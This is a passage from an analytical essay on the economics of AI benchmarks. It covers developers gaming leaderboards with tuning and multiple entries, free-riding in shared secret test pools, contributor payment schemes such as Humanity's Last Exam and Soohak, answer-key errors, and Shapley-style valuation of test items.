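where e_r is the extra training that the model in rank r needs to overtake the one above, c is its cost, and the right-hand side is the reward for moving up a place. If overtaking is cheaper than that for even one model, no equilibrium exists and developers keep leapfrogging each other. Tuning helps because training has diminishing returns: the more practice every model has had, the more it costs to pull ahead.

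The proof needs several conditions:

- Training costs rise at least in proportion to the amount of training.
- An abler model scores higher after equal training.
- Scores level off as training continues.
- The extra training that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.
- Developers know one another's abilities, and ties don't favour the weaker model.

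Chen and colleagues checked the conditions on scores with five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, using size as a stand-in for ability. On Winogrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, 18 extra training steps could change the ranking without prior tuning. If every model had first been tuned for 3,000 steps, it would take 384,668 extra steps. The second number is extrapolated from curves fitted to runs of up to 3,000 steps, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the steep rise is believable.

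The size of the rewards also matters. In Chen and colleagues' model, a large gap in reward between adjacent ranks drives developers to train for the test. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) concludes instead that steeper prizes reduce manipulation in contests between people. The results differ because these contestants can also respond with creative work, which the organiser wants, whereas Chen and colleagues' developers can only train for the benchmark.

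Using tune-before-test in an evaluation commons would raise problems that the theoretical model does not cover. The curator would need permission and technical access to train each company's model, as well as practice data that resembles the secret items. Retired items could serve as that data. Tuning would also change what a safety test measures, because a model that has just practised refusing dangerous requests differs from the one the public will use. A pass mark set for untuned models would no longer apply.

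### Hidden items that measure something else

Secrecy can also make scores less informative if the hidden items differ from what the test claims to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of users and 13 benchmarks over 40 rounds. Models had six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each benchmark weighted these differently. It measured the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs best matched that benchmark.

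When all the benchmarks went from public to private, the gap narrowed on ten and widened on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. On Clinical Reasoning, for example, the gap widened because the simulated private version shifted some weight from knowledge, which the benchmark mainly tests, to reasoning. Developers had invested more in reasoning because the 13 benchmarks together reward it more. A hypothetical model that scores 0.7 on reasoning and 0.5 on knowledge would get 0.57 with 65% of the weight on knowledge. Equal weights would raise its score to 0.60 without making its users better off.

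The shift therefore comes from the change of weights, not from secrecy itself. When Dave and colleagues kept the public weights and changed only how the scores were reported, each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. In the runs where developers followed simple rules, at least 93% of the shift came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. So the simulation barely tests the central claim of *Strategic Evaluation*, that secrecy makes developers train more broadly.

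Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses, and which benchmarks widen depends partly on the starting mix. When the opening set included a test of specialist expertise, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. It is still sensible for the curator of a commons to split items at random into public and hidden parts, because this keeps the weights the same on average, whereas hiding the hardest or oddest items changes what the score means.

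### Entering many variants

A developer that cannot predict the test can still take it many times. Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few favoured companies do this and withhold the scores they disliked. They studied two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025, so their findings don't cover the site's later policy.

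They recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a disclosed number of variants, such as three at a time. On the hidden set of 1,000 items discussed earlier, choosing the best of three equally good variants raises the score by about 1.1 points on average, compared with 2.5 for the best of 27. But a limit on simultaneous variants does not stop a company from testing three more next month, so permanently publishing every score matters more.

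Even if everything is published, developers still have an incentive to enter near-copies of their models openly. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, compare each copy to a lottery ticket, because it gets its own random draw of votes and the developer benefits from the luckiest. If ten developers have equally good models and one of them enters five copies, that developer's chance of coming first rises from 10% to 5/14, or 36%. In simulations based on Arena's rankings of January 2026, adding a single copy moved some models up seven places or more. The gains were largest in specialised rankings with few votes per pair of models.

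Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. The platform then gives each model the lowest score among itself and the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose two identical copies happen to score 1,510 and 1,490. If the developer ranked the luckier copy first, its best published score is 1,510. If it ranked the other one first, both copies get 1,490. The average of these two best scores is 1,500, the same as for a single entry. In the simulations, copies brought almost no gain under this rule.

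Hays and colleagues designed the rule for votes, but it should also work for held-out items. A developer's best published score is always that of the model it named first, so the rule in effect makes developers declare their main entry in advance. On a hazard test where lower scores are better, the curator would raise scores to the highest instead of lowering them to the lowest.

The rule has weaknesses. A developer may not know which of its models is better, and a badly mistaken order makes the ranking less accurate. A developer may also misreport the order to protect, say, an open model that competes in a separate category. The rule also doesn't cover variants that a company tests privately and never enters. Hays and colleagues point out that private testing gives no unfair advantage if the platform collects fresh votes after release. A commons could do the same by rescoring the chosen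 variant on items not used to choose it. On average, this would remove what the variant gained by luck in the first scoring, but the developer might see a second set of items.

Finally, a developer could enter copies one after another, each time ranking the newest first, until one scores well by chance. A commons that tests in rounds can prevent this within a round by collecting all entries and their rankings before it publishes any scores.

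## Why shared test sets are under-supplied and how contributors are paid

Replacing items and correcting a test's mix both require someone to keep writing new items. In an evaluation commons, each organisation bears the full cost of the items it writes but shares the benefit with everyone else. Each therefore does better by leaving the writing to others, which economists call free-riding.

### The case for letting others do it

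Take the five organisations with 200 items each. Suppose that a batch costs its author $20,000, or $100 an item, and that each batch improves the scores by an amount worth $10,000 to every organisation. The group gains $50,000 for every $20,000 spent, but the author alone loses $10,000. One organisation's payoff depends on how many of the other four contribute:

| | None of the others | Two of the others | All four others |
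|---|---|---|---|
| It contributes | −$10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| It stays out | $0 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Staying out is worth $10,000 more in every column. If all five reason this way, they end up with nothing instead of $30,000 each.

An organisation that values a batch at more than $20,000 would write it even if nobody else contributed. This may be why large AI companies write so many tests for their own use. They have less reason to share those tests, since sharing helps competitors and gives the items more chances to leak.

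Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the general problem. A benchmark's producer captures only a fraction α of the value that a valid test creates. Society does best if investment I continues until

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I),

where B is the benchmark's validity, V is its value to society and C is the cost of investing. The producer multiplies the left-hand side by α and so stops earlier. How much earlier depends on how quickly the value of extra items falls. Suppose that value grows with the square root of the number of items, as the precision of a score does, and that every item costs the same. A producer who captures a fifth of the value then writes only α², or one twenty-fifth, of the items that would be best for everyone.

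### What each reward encourages

A funder can try to close the gap with money, credit or access. To compare these, suppose that an organisation can also submit a careless batch, which costs $2,000 and is worth nothing to anyone. The next table shows how much an organisation gains compared with staying out, when the other four contribute sound batches. Nobody checks the items except the prize judges, who can recognise sound work.

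| Reward | 200 sound items | 200 careless items | One sound item |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$10,000 | −$2,000 | −$50 |
| $60 per item | $2,000 | $10,000 | $10 |
| $60,000 prize for the best batch | $2,000 on average | −$2,000 | −$50 |
| Authorship, worth $12,000 to the contributor | $2,000 | $10,000 | $11,950 |
| Results only for contributors | $30,000 | $38,000 | $39,950 |

Flat pay makes honest work worthwhile, but an author gains five times as much from a careless batch as from an honest one. Without checks, the funder would be better off paying nothing.

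A prize rewards quality if the judges can see it. The prize also discourages anyone who doesn't expect to win. An organisation with a 10% chance of winning, instead of the 20% assumed in the table, would lose $4,000 on average by entering.

Offering contributors authorship costs the funder nothing and appeals to academics, though probably much less to companies. If one accepted test item earns full credit, few contributors have a reason to write a second.

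Restricting the results to contributors gives the strongest incentive to contribute, but only once others have contributed. The first organisation to join the pool still loses $10,000, so a few founders have to commit together. The restriction also excludes regulators and the public, which defeats much of the purpose of a safety test.

Vetting changes this table more than any choice of reward does. If the curator rejects careless batches and gives their contributors nothing, the middle column falls to −$2,000 in every row. Requiring a minimum contribution addresses the last column. But vetting costs money, and members can just as easily let others pay for it.

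### What three projects paid

Humanity's Last Exam, the very hard question set mentioned earlier, offered contributors both prize money and authorship. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

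Nearly 1,000 people supplied the 2,500 public questions, an average of about two and a half each, which is roughly what one would expect when a single question earns full credit. Some wrote far more. One contributor's web page, titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists 14 accepted questions and $500 in total prize money, or about $36 a question, and few experts would do this for the money alone.

Soohak, a mathematics test built for a South Korean government competition between AI developers, worked more like a set of bounties. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *SOOHAK* a pool of $260,000, payments of $36 to $3,623 per accepted question, and a limit of $20,000 per person. The payment depended on which AI models failed the question. Questions that only small or medium-sized open models failed went into an easier set of 702, and those that large open models also failed went into the "Challenge"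 set of 340.

Contributors were paid only after their questions passed vetting. They also had to sign a confidentiality agreement and transfer all rights, so they could not reuse or publish the questions they sold. Only two reviewers could see a submission before its author agreed to include it, and they deleted it at once if the author withdrew. These precautions are sensible for a secret test, but the transfer of rights may put off some researchers, because several contributors drew their questions from problems they were currently thinking about.

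The scheme's five most prolific invited contributors, all students, submitted 434 questions, most of which went into the easier set. Their habits therefore shaped a large part of that set, which can make a test less representative even if every question is sound. None of these students was among the five highest earners, who were mostly professors and received $68,000 between them.

Son and colleagues also admit to an "incentive misalignment". Original contest-style problems took a long time to write but seldom qualified for Challenge rates, so contributors found it safer to build questions from specialised research papers. For the easier set, contributors commonly reworked existing contest problems. The pay rates thus shaped the test's content according to what a few AI models happened to find difficult. A classifier labelled 146 of the 340 Challenge questions as olympiad or undergraduate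 material.

The third project paid by volume. INCLUDE-2.0 is a public collection of more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from regional school and professional exams. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, let the people who supplied new material choose between money and co-authorship. For up to 2,000 questions, the payment was

P = N × (r + b) × m,

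where N is the number of questions. The basic rate r rose from $0.50 for contributions of 300–500 questions to $0.70 for those above 1,200. The bonus b was $0.05 if the source needed manual extraction, and the multiplier m was 1.05 for one or two subjects and 1.10 for three or more.

The formula has some odd effects. The higher rate applies to the whole batch, so the 501st question raises the basic payment from $250 to just over $300. Beyond 2,000 questions, contributors received only $50 per extra thousand, or five cents each. The diversity bonus is also smaller than it looks, because a contribution on a single subject already earns 5%. Adding a third subject to a batch of 1,000 questions raises the payment by only $32.50, from $682.50 to $715, which would hardly justify the work of finding another exam.

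The formula does not account for whether a question is correct, hard or unusual. Romanou and colleagues relied on native speakers to check the extracted text, which is reasonable when an exam board has already written the questions and answers. If contributors wrote new secret questions, the same formula would reward careless work.

None of the three schemes ties payment to whether an item stays secret. Soohak's contributors had a legal duty of confidentiality but had no money at stake once the project had paid them.

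### The errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Rewarding questions that AI models get wrong also rewards questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Humanity's Last Exam logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 stumped the models and went to human reviewers. If each attempt was a separate question and only 5% had wrong keys, those 3,500 bad questions would have made up 27% of what the reviewers received.

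The reviewers evidently missed many of them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several AI models tried each question eight times to see whether they could reproduce the answer. Where a question seemed faulty but repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and in-house experts chose the final version. The auditors found 668 questions sound as published, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

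These counts aren't an error rate, because some of the revisions changed only the explanation, which isn't scored. The models' scores give a better estimate. Correcting the test raised their scores by about 8 to 12 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The overall gain was 26% of the gain on the changed questions for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that affected scoring. Some of the uncertain questions may also be wrong.

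Son and colleagues cite similar evidence from an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse. According to its title, about 30% of answers in chemistry and biology are probably wrong.

The audit warrants caution for two reasons. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, and the test is used to evaluate its Qwen models, although the Qwen model in the results gained no more than most of its competitors. They also used models' answers to help find suspect questions, so some corrections may have favoured answers that models tend to give, whether or not they are right, although the experts' review should have limited this.

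The corrections left the seven models in the same order, except that one tie was broken. Some gaps narrowed. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 7.1 points before the corrections and by 4.9 after. As with the careless contributor in the five-organisation example, the wrong answer keys matter more to a regulator with a fixed pass mark than to someone choosing between models.

Soohak's error rate seems to be much lower. An outside organisation examined a random sample and raised concerns about roughly 5% of the questions. Son and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit because some of the concerns were misunderstandings. That holds only if the examiners noticed nearly every error, and they may well have missed some in research-level mathematics. If they noticed half, the true figure could be 10%.

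Outsiders could audit Humanity's Last Exam only because its organisers had published most of it. They also kept a private set, which came from the same process and probably contains similar errors that outsiders cannot find. If a commons publishes a random part of each retired batch to check for contamination, it could also pay experts to audit that part and so estimate the error rate of the items still secret.

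### Whether hard items are running out

Money can only buy items that somebody is able to write, and Esposito and Zhang think such people are becoming scarce. In their model, an item of difficulty θ distinguishes between leading models of ability c by an amount

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where φ is largest when its argument is zero, and z measures how far the item has leaked or developers have trained for it. An item is therefore most useful when its difficulty matches the models' ability. As models improve, only the hardest items still separate them, and few experts can write those. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of replacing worn-out items will rise at an accelerating rate.

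The acceleration is an assumption of the model. The evidence offered for it is pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. Across more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, hourly pay for this work averaged 15–25% more than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

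These data show that harder work costs more per hour, but not that the cost is rising, because they compare different tasks rather than different years. They also come from one platform and include work on training models as well as testing them.

Soohak offers a little direct evidence that hard questions now take more effort to write. One contributor recalled that, in an earlier project in 2025, a single research paper could sometimes yield a hard question. As models got better at searching the literature, this worked less well, and question writers increasingly had to combine several papers. A single Challenge question often took a day or more.

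INCLUDE-2.0 is good evidence that people who aren't elite experts can write items that separate the best models. On questions about local knowledge, such as regional history and customs, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75.2%, GPT-5.5 72.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 67.0%. New questions of this kind cost less than a dollar each to collect. Some of the spread may come from different settings, since GPT-5.5 ran with low reasoning. Still, a test can stay informative quite cheaply if it covers topics that developers have neglected.

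Safety tests with a fixed pass mark also avoid much of the problem, because they need new items when the old ones leak, but the new items don't have to be harder.

The shortage is probably real for tests that rank the leading models on academic problems, and much less serious elsewhere. Checking questions may limit supply more than writing them. Even with several teams of experts, Zhai and colleagues could not settle 28% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, though partly because they attempted repairs only in fields where experts can agree on an answer. In subjects where models now outperform most specialists, hardly anyone may soon be able to check the hardest answers, whatever the pay.

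### Who could run a common pool

Public funding is the standard remedy for free-riding, and Soohak shows that it can work. The South Korean government provided about $550,000, or roughly $480 for each of the 1,141 questions, and the project took about five months. The total includes 99 questions that failed quality control because they were ill-posed and that now test whether a model notices the flaw. A company with a commercial interest in one model's score would have had less reason to pay for a test that served every competitor.

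Esposito and Zhang want permanent institutions of this kind, independent of developers and modelled on national standards bodies. These would keep current items secret but publish who governs the test, how they choose item writers, how they check for leaks and when they retire items. In the model, revealing items always reduces validity, but only because the model leaves out the errors that outsiders find in published items. Humanity's Last Exam suggests that finding these errors can be a large benefit.

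MLCommons is the nearest thing to such a body in industry. It gives developers practice prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark and scores their models on hidden ones. Developers can prepare openly, so they have somewhat less need to obtain the hidden prompts. An unusually large gap between a model's practice and hidden scores would also be a warning that its developer had trained on the practice prompts. A consortium can spread the cost among its members, but it has to keep any developers among them away from the hidden prompts and from decisions about what to test.

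Governments have jointly tested models through the network of public institutes mentioned earlier, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Best Practice* lists its members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, which founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It covers how to choose and run existing tests but expressly excludes how to build new ones, which is the part that free-riding affects most.

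Another AAIMES Network document, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government, comes closer to proposing a commons. It recommends holding back part of every test set and describes this as a good role for impartial bodies such as the network's own institutes. How much to hold back is still under debate, but the document suggests that contamination would fall greatly only if a large proportion were withheld, because developers can use published items to generate similar training data. Evaluators could share items about weapons or cyberattacks with carefully vetted recipients who have a legitimate need for them.

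*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) similarly calls for a single trusted protocol for storing and using private tests. It describes inspect_evals, a free collection of more than 70 published tests that volunteers adapt to run on common software. The UK's AI Security Institute and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for the work. The maintainers have trouble obtaining results on private tests because each one has its own access rules.

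Volunteers work in groups of five to ten under a project manager and review one another's code. But checking the code with a full test run can be expensive, so they often check only 10–20% of the data or stop at $100 of computing costs. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss rare but important cases.

They also raise the main objections to a central repository. It could become a single point of failure, spread one group's mistakes to everyone, and lead the whole field to neglect whatever its tests leave out. The first objection is especially serious for a secret pool, where the risk depends on who holds the items. Suppose each organisation independently has a 5% chance of leaking its items in a given year. If all five members hold all 1,000 items, the chance that the whole pool leaks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single central curator would cut that to 5%.

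If each member instead holds only its own 200 items and runs them on request, the chance of some leak is again 23%, but a typical leak exposes only a fifth of the pool. The curator can then drop those items and still have 800. But members can no longer check one another's work, so they have to trust each other to have done it. Sealed hardware like that in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot could let members run the tests without exposing the items to developers, but it cannot verify the answer keys.

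## Paying for items by what they add to the test

Under a flat fee, a curator pays as much for a batch of items that repeats what the pool already contains as for one that makes the scores more precise. The curator could instead measure what each contribution adds and pay accordingly. Researchers call this data valuation and have developed it almost entirely for training data. The same formulas work for test items, but they need a different measure of value, because the usual one is how much the data improves a model trained on it.

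### Dividing the credit

Let v(S) be the value of a pool that holds only the contributions in the set S, and let N be the full pool, with n contributors. The simplest measure is the leave-one-out value, which is what the pool would lose if contributor i withdrew:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

The Shapley value instead imagines the contributors joining one at a time, and averages what i adds over every possible order. If Δⱼ(i) is the average amount that i adds to a pool of j − 1 others, then

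Shapley(i) = (Δ₁(i) + Δ₂(i) + … + Δₙ(i))/n.

Leave-one-out is just the last term, Δₙ(i). The Banzhaf value gives every subset of the other contributors the same weight:

Banzhaf(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Medium-sized pools then count most, because there are more of them. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, let the user choose which sizes count. Their value is Σ pⱼΔⱼ(i), with weights

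pⱼ = C(n − 1, j − 1) × B(j + β − 1, n − j + α)/B(α, β),

where C counts combinations and B is the beta function from calculus. Setting α = β = 1 gives the Shapley value. Raising α shifts the weight towards small pools, and raising β moves the result towards leave-one-out.

All these measures treat identical contributors identically and give nothing to a contributor who never adds anything. When v is a sum of separate scores, they also give each contributor the sum of their values under those scores. Leave-one-out meets all three conditions, so the conditions don't single out the Shapley value. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), which brought the Shapley value to training data, states that they do and that leave-one-out fails them. The Shapley value is the only measure that also meets a fourth condition, that the contributors' values sum to v(N). Kwon and Zou drop this condition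 because machine-learning researchers mostly want to rank data. A curator dividing a fixed sum has more reason to care about it.

Leave-one-out takes n + 1 valuations for n contributors, while the exact Shapley value takes one for every subset, or 32 for five contributors and over a million for 20. With training data, each valuation means training a model. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders and stop adding data in each order when further additions barely change the result. Valuing test items takes much less computation, because the curator can run each model once on every item, store the results and recompute the scores for any subset.

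Retraining also adds noise. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) valued 20 images five times, changing only the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.04 for Shapley and 0.86 for Banzhaf. They also prove that Banzhaf tolerates the largest errors in v before it can reverse the order of two clearly different contributors. Its advantage grows exponentially with n but is small for five contributors. By their formulas, Banzhaf then tolerates 2.8 times as much error as leave-one-out, and Shapley tolerates 2.4 times as much as leave-one-out. Since stored test results don't change from one valuation to the next, a commons has little reason to prefer Banzhaf on these grounds.

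### A yardstick that does not exist yet

Ghorbani and Zou define v(S) as the accuracy of a model trained on S, measured on a test set chosen in advance. Using this method to value test items would be circular, because it requires someone to already have a test that everyone trusts, and an evaluation commons exists to build such a test.

Newer work also starts from an existing reference set. *SecDVA* (2026) defines a dataset's value relative to a given benchmark. *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026) extends valuation to the people who label data, but compares their work with a "gold standard" set that the buyer already holds.

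Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Distribution Valuation*, point out that a reference set may not exist, that sellers may disagree about it, and that dishonest sellers may tailor their data to it. They build a reference by mixing all the sellers' data in equal parts, and value each seller's data by how closely it resembles the mixture. This method suits a market in which everyone sells samples of the same thing, with some contamination. In a test pool, it would penalise the only contributor who covers a neglected hazard, because that contributor's items resemble nobody else's.

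The formulas for dividing credit work with any function v that assigns a number to each possible pool of test items. They therefore don't require a reference set, but the curator has to decide what makes a pool valuable.

### Less uncertainty about the scores

One way to value a pool of items is by how much it reduces uncertainty about a model's score or about the difference between two models' scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides the standard errors needed to calculate this reduction.

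Take the five contributors with 200 items each. Before the test, suppose that the curator's uncertainty about the gap between models A and B has a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25. With k batches, the measured gap has a variance of about 15.06/k. Combining the two by Bayes' rule leaves a variance of 1/(1/25 + k/15.06), so k batches remove the fraction

v(k) = k/(k + 0.602).

One batch removes 62% of the variance, two remove 77%, three 83%, four 87% and all five 89%. The credit for that 89% depends heavily on the rule:

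| Rule | Value of each contributor | Sum over all five | Share of the pool's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.023 | 0.12 | 13% |
| Beta (α = 1, β = 4) | 0.048 | 0.24 | 27% |
| Banzhaf | 0.110 | 0.55 | 61% |
| Shapley | 0.179 | 0.89 | 100% |
| Beta (α = 4, β = 1) | 0.365 | 1.82 | 204% |

Leave-one-out pays so little because each contributor adds little to the test once the other four have contributed. The last rule pays so much because it gives most of the weight to the first batches to arrive and treats every contributor as if it were usually among them.

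A curator with a fixed budget can rescale the payments under any of these rules to fit it, and five equal contributors then get a fifth each. With unequal contributors, the shares depend on the rule. If one organisation supplies 600 of the 1,000 items and four others supply 100 each, the large one gets 75% of the money under leave-one-out, 46% under Banzhaf and 40% under Shapley. Under Shapley, it would have a motive to pose as several smaller contributors.

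The result also depends on the curator's starting uncertainty and statistical methods. If the starting uncertainty were 2 points instead of 5, leave-one-out would pay out 48% of the pool's value. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that comparing models on the same items, and averaging over repeated answers, can reveal differences several times smaller. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them item by item cuts each contributor's leave-one-out value from 0.023 to 0.013, even though the contributor's items are the same.

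Similar items are worth less than the same number of independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, reports that standard errors can more than triple when they account for related observations. Tripling the standard error multiplies the variance by nine, so 200 such items would carry about as much information as 22 independent ones.

This measure's biggest weakness is that a precise score can be wrong. In the earlier example, one contributor fabricated yes-or-no items with coin-flip answers. That batch would earn about 60% as much credit for information as an honest one if it were judged by its standard error. The curator should therefore apply the measure only to items that have passed vetting.

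### Telling models apart

The curator could instead reward items that strong models pass and weak ones fail. *Learning More from Less* (2026) scores items with a standard measure from exam design, the pass rate among the top 27% of models minus the pass rate among the bottom 27%. If 90% of the top group and 40% of the bottom group pass an item, it scores 0.5. Items with wrong answer keys tend to score low, so this measure catches some of the careless work that the uncertainty measure misses.

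It is also easy to compute. If a pool's value is the sum of its items' scores, all the rules above pay each contributor the total for its own items. But a sum ignores overlap between items. *EffiEval* (2025) uses a measure for whole sets that avoids this problem, the share of model pairs whose score ranges stay separate when the test is repeated.

But an item can separate models for the wrong reason, such as an odd answer format that only some of them handle. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a system for generating safety tests, therefore treats validity as a separate requirement. The measure also ranks the models by their scores on the pool itself, so whoever supplies most of the items largely decides which models count as strong. And it gives nothing for an item that every model passes. A regulator with a fixed pass mark may want many such items, because they would show if a later model failed.

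### Covering a neglected hazard

Existing tests cover hazards unevenly. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to the risks that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Questions about hallucination, bias and unreliability dominated, while some critical capabilities for autonomous action had no questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks specified in advance.

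A curator can reward coverage by giving each hazard a weight and giving less credit for each additional item on the same hazard. Suppose two hazards matter equally, the pool has 800 items on the first and none on the second, and the uncertainty formula above applies to each separately. A batch of 200 items would add 27 times as much value on the second hazard as on the first.

This seems the most useful addition for a safety test, since it pays people to fill gaps that paying by volume leaves open. But somebody has to set the weights, and a developer would prefer high weights for hazards its model handles well. Labels can also exaggerate coverage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found nine benchmarks for one category of risk, all of which gave the AI only restricted tools in an isolated environment. And if pay is based on a list of hazards, people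 earn nothing for finding one that isn't on it.

### Changing what developers improve

The measures so far treat a test purely as an instrument. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, also consider how developers respond to it. In their model, the test's designer announces how much each item counts, and a developer who dislikes risk decides how much to spend on improving each ability. With a single item, the best weight is

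xw/(x + rs),

where w is the social value of a better score, x is how readily effort improves the score, s is the noise in the result and r is the developer's dislike of risk. For many items, the weights are (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where Σ records the noise and M records how far the same training improves different items together.

Haupt and colleagues use this to weight items, not to pay for them, but their objective also implies a value for each item. At the best weight, a single item adds x²w²/(2(x + rs)) to social welfare. With w = 1, an item with x = 4 and rs = 1 has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 1.6, while an item with x = 1 and rs = 4 has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 0.1.

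They estimated these quantities separately for a collection of well-known public benchmarks. They based social value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. Fine-tuning (training on example answers) was the cheapest way to improve 50% of the items, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for 35%, and more basic training on text for 14%. Scoring by a plain average of all items therefore encourages developers to work on whatever a little fine-tuning can fix.

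The estimates come from models with 4 billion and 410 million parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones, and Haupt and colleagues do not calculate a final set of weights. For safety tests, the valuation model is also open to objection in principle because it accounts for how a test steers developers but not for what users learn from it. A hazard that developers cannot easily reduce therefore gets a low value, even though it may be the one that a regulator most needs to measure.

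### How much freedom the choice leaves

None of these measures is clearly right, which gives the curator considerable power. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, show that small, defensible changes to v can shift large amounts of credit. They also describe easy ways for a biased valuer to search for a version of v that favours chosen contributors. For example, the valuer can change how v treats very small pools, which no one would use in practice but which still enter the Shapley average.

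The same thing can happen with test items. In the pool with one large and four small contributors, the large one had 40% of the Shapley value. Suppose the curator decides that a pool of fewer than 400 items is useless as a test and gives it a value of zero. This rule is reasonable and doesn't change the value of the full pool, but it raises the large contributor's share to 80%. Leave-one-out isn't affected, because it doesn't use the values of small pools.

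*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) presents a way to check how much a ranking of training data depends on the choice of v. A curator could run a similar check, but publishing v before anyone submits items is the more important safeguard.

### Why a value makes a poor price

The curator can't set a price for a batch from what it adds alone, because contributors also have costs that only they know. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) studies a market in which sellers of training data report their costs and a platform then decides how much data to take from each, to maximise the buyers' benefit minus the reported costs.

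Suppose the platform pays leave-one-out values. Let c be the seller's true cost per unit, r its reported cost and f the amount the platform takes from it. If the seller raises r slightly, its profit changes at the rate

(r − c) × df/dr + Σ rₖ × dfₖ/dr,

where the sum runs over the other sellers. An honest seller has r = c, so the first term is zero. The second term is the change in the other sellers' costs as the platform adjusts its purchases, and it is generally not zero. If the platform replaces some of this seller's data with other people's, the term is positive and exaggerating pays. The flaw is that leave-one-out credits the seller with benefits that come from the replacement data, and never charges it for what those data cost.

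For Shapley payments, Fan and colleagues give a brief argument rather than a full derivation. They also simulated a market with one buyer and three sellers. One seller, whose true cost was 5, maximized its earnings by reporting a cost of 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments.

The same problem arises with test items. Suppose that removing all uncertainty about the gap between A and B would be worth $1 million to the members of the commons together. The fifth batch is then worth about $23,400 and costs $20,000 to write, so the curator should buy it. A sixth organisation offers an equally good batch for $21,000. The curator would not buy a sixth batch, but would buy this one if any of the first five organisations dropped out. Each of the five is therefore replaceable and receives a leave-one-out payment of zero, so it would do better to quote more than $21,000 and lose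 the sale.

Shapley payments can give contributors a reason to understate their costs. Without the sixth organisation, each of the five has a Shapley value of about $178,500. Suppose one of them would have to spend $60,000 to write its batch, enough that the pool is better off without it. If the curator selects contributors by reported cost and pays them their Shapley values, this organisation can claim a cost of $20,000, be selected, and make a profit of about $118,500.

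Fan and colleagues propose two older payment rules. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule pays each seller the difference it makes to everyone else, including the costs it saves. Each of the five would get $21,000, the cost of the replacement, as in the reverse auction described earlier. The Myerson rule pays

r × f(r) + ∫ f(u) du, with the integral running from r to infinity.

For a batch that the curator takes whole or not at all, this payment equals the highest cost at which the curator would still accept the batch. Fan and colleagues prove that no smaller payment can make honesty every seller's best strategy and keep every seller willing to take part. The two rules coincide when the platform can choose any quantities.

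These results make leave-one-out look better. With no sixth organisation, the truthful payment is exactly the leave-one-out value, $23,400 each. The five contributors receive $117,000 in total for work that cost them $100,000, and the rest of the pool's $892,500 value stays with the people who use the scores. Paying out only 13% of the value is enough to get the items written, though it may look unfair.

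The guarantee requires the buyers' benefits to be public knowledge. If they are, and returns diminish, the buyers can split the payments so that none of them loses. But if buyers also have private values, Fan and colleagues prove that no rule can always ensure honesty, voluntary participation, the best choice of data, and enough money from buyers to cover what sellers are paid. Their model also assumes that buyers and sellers are separate. In a commons, the same organisation writes items and uses the results, so it can misstate both its costs and its benefits.

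### Auctions that score quality

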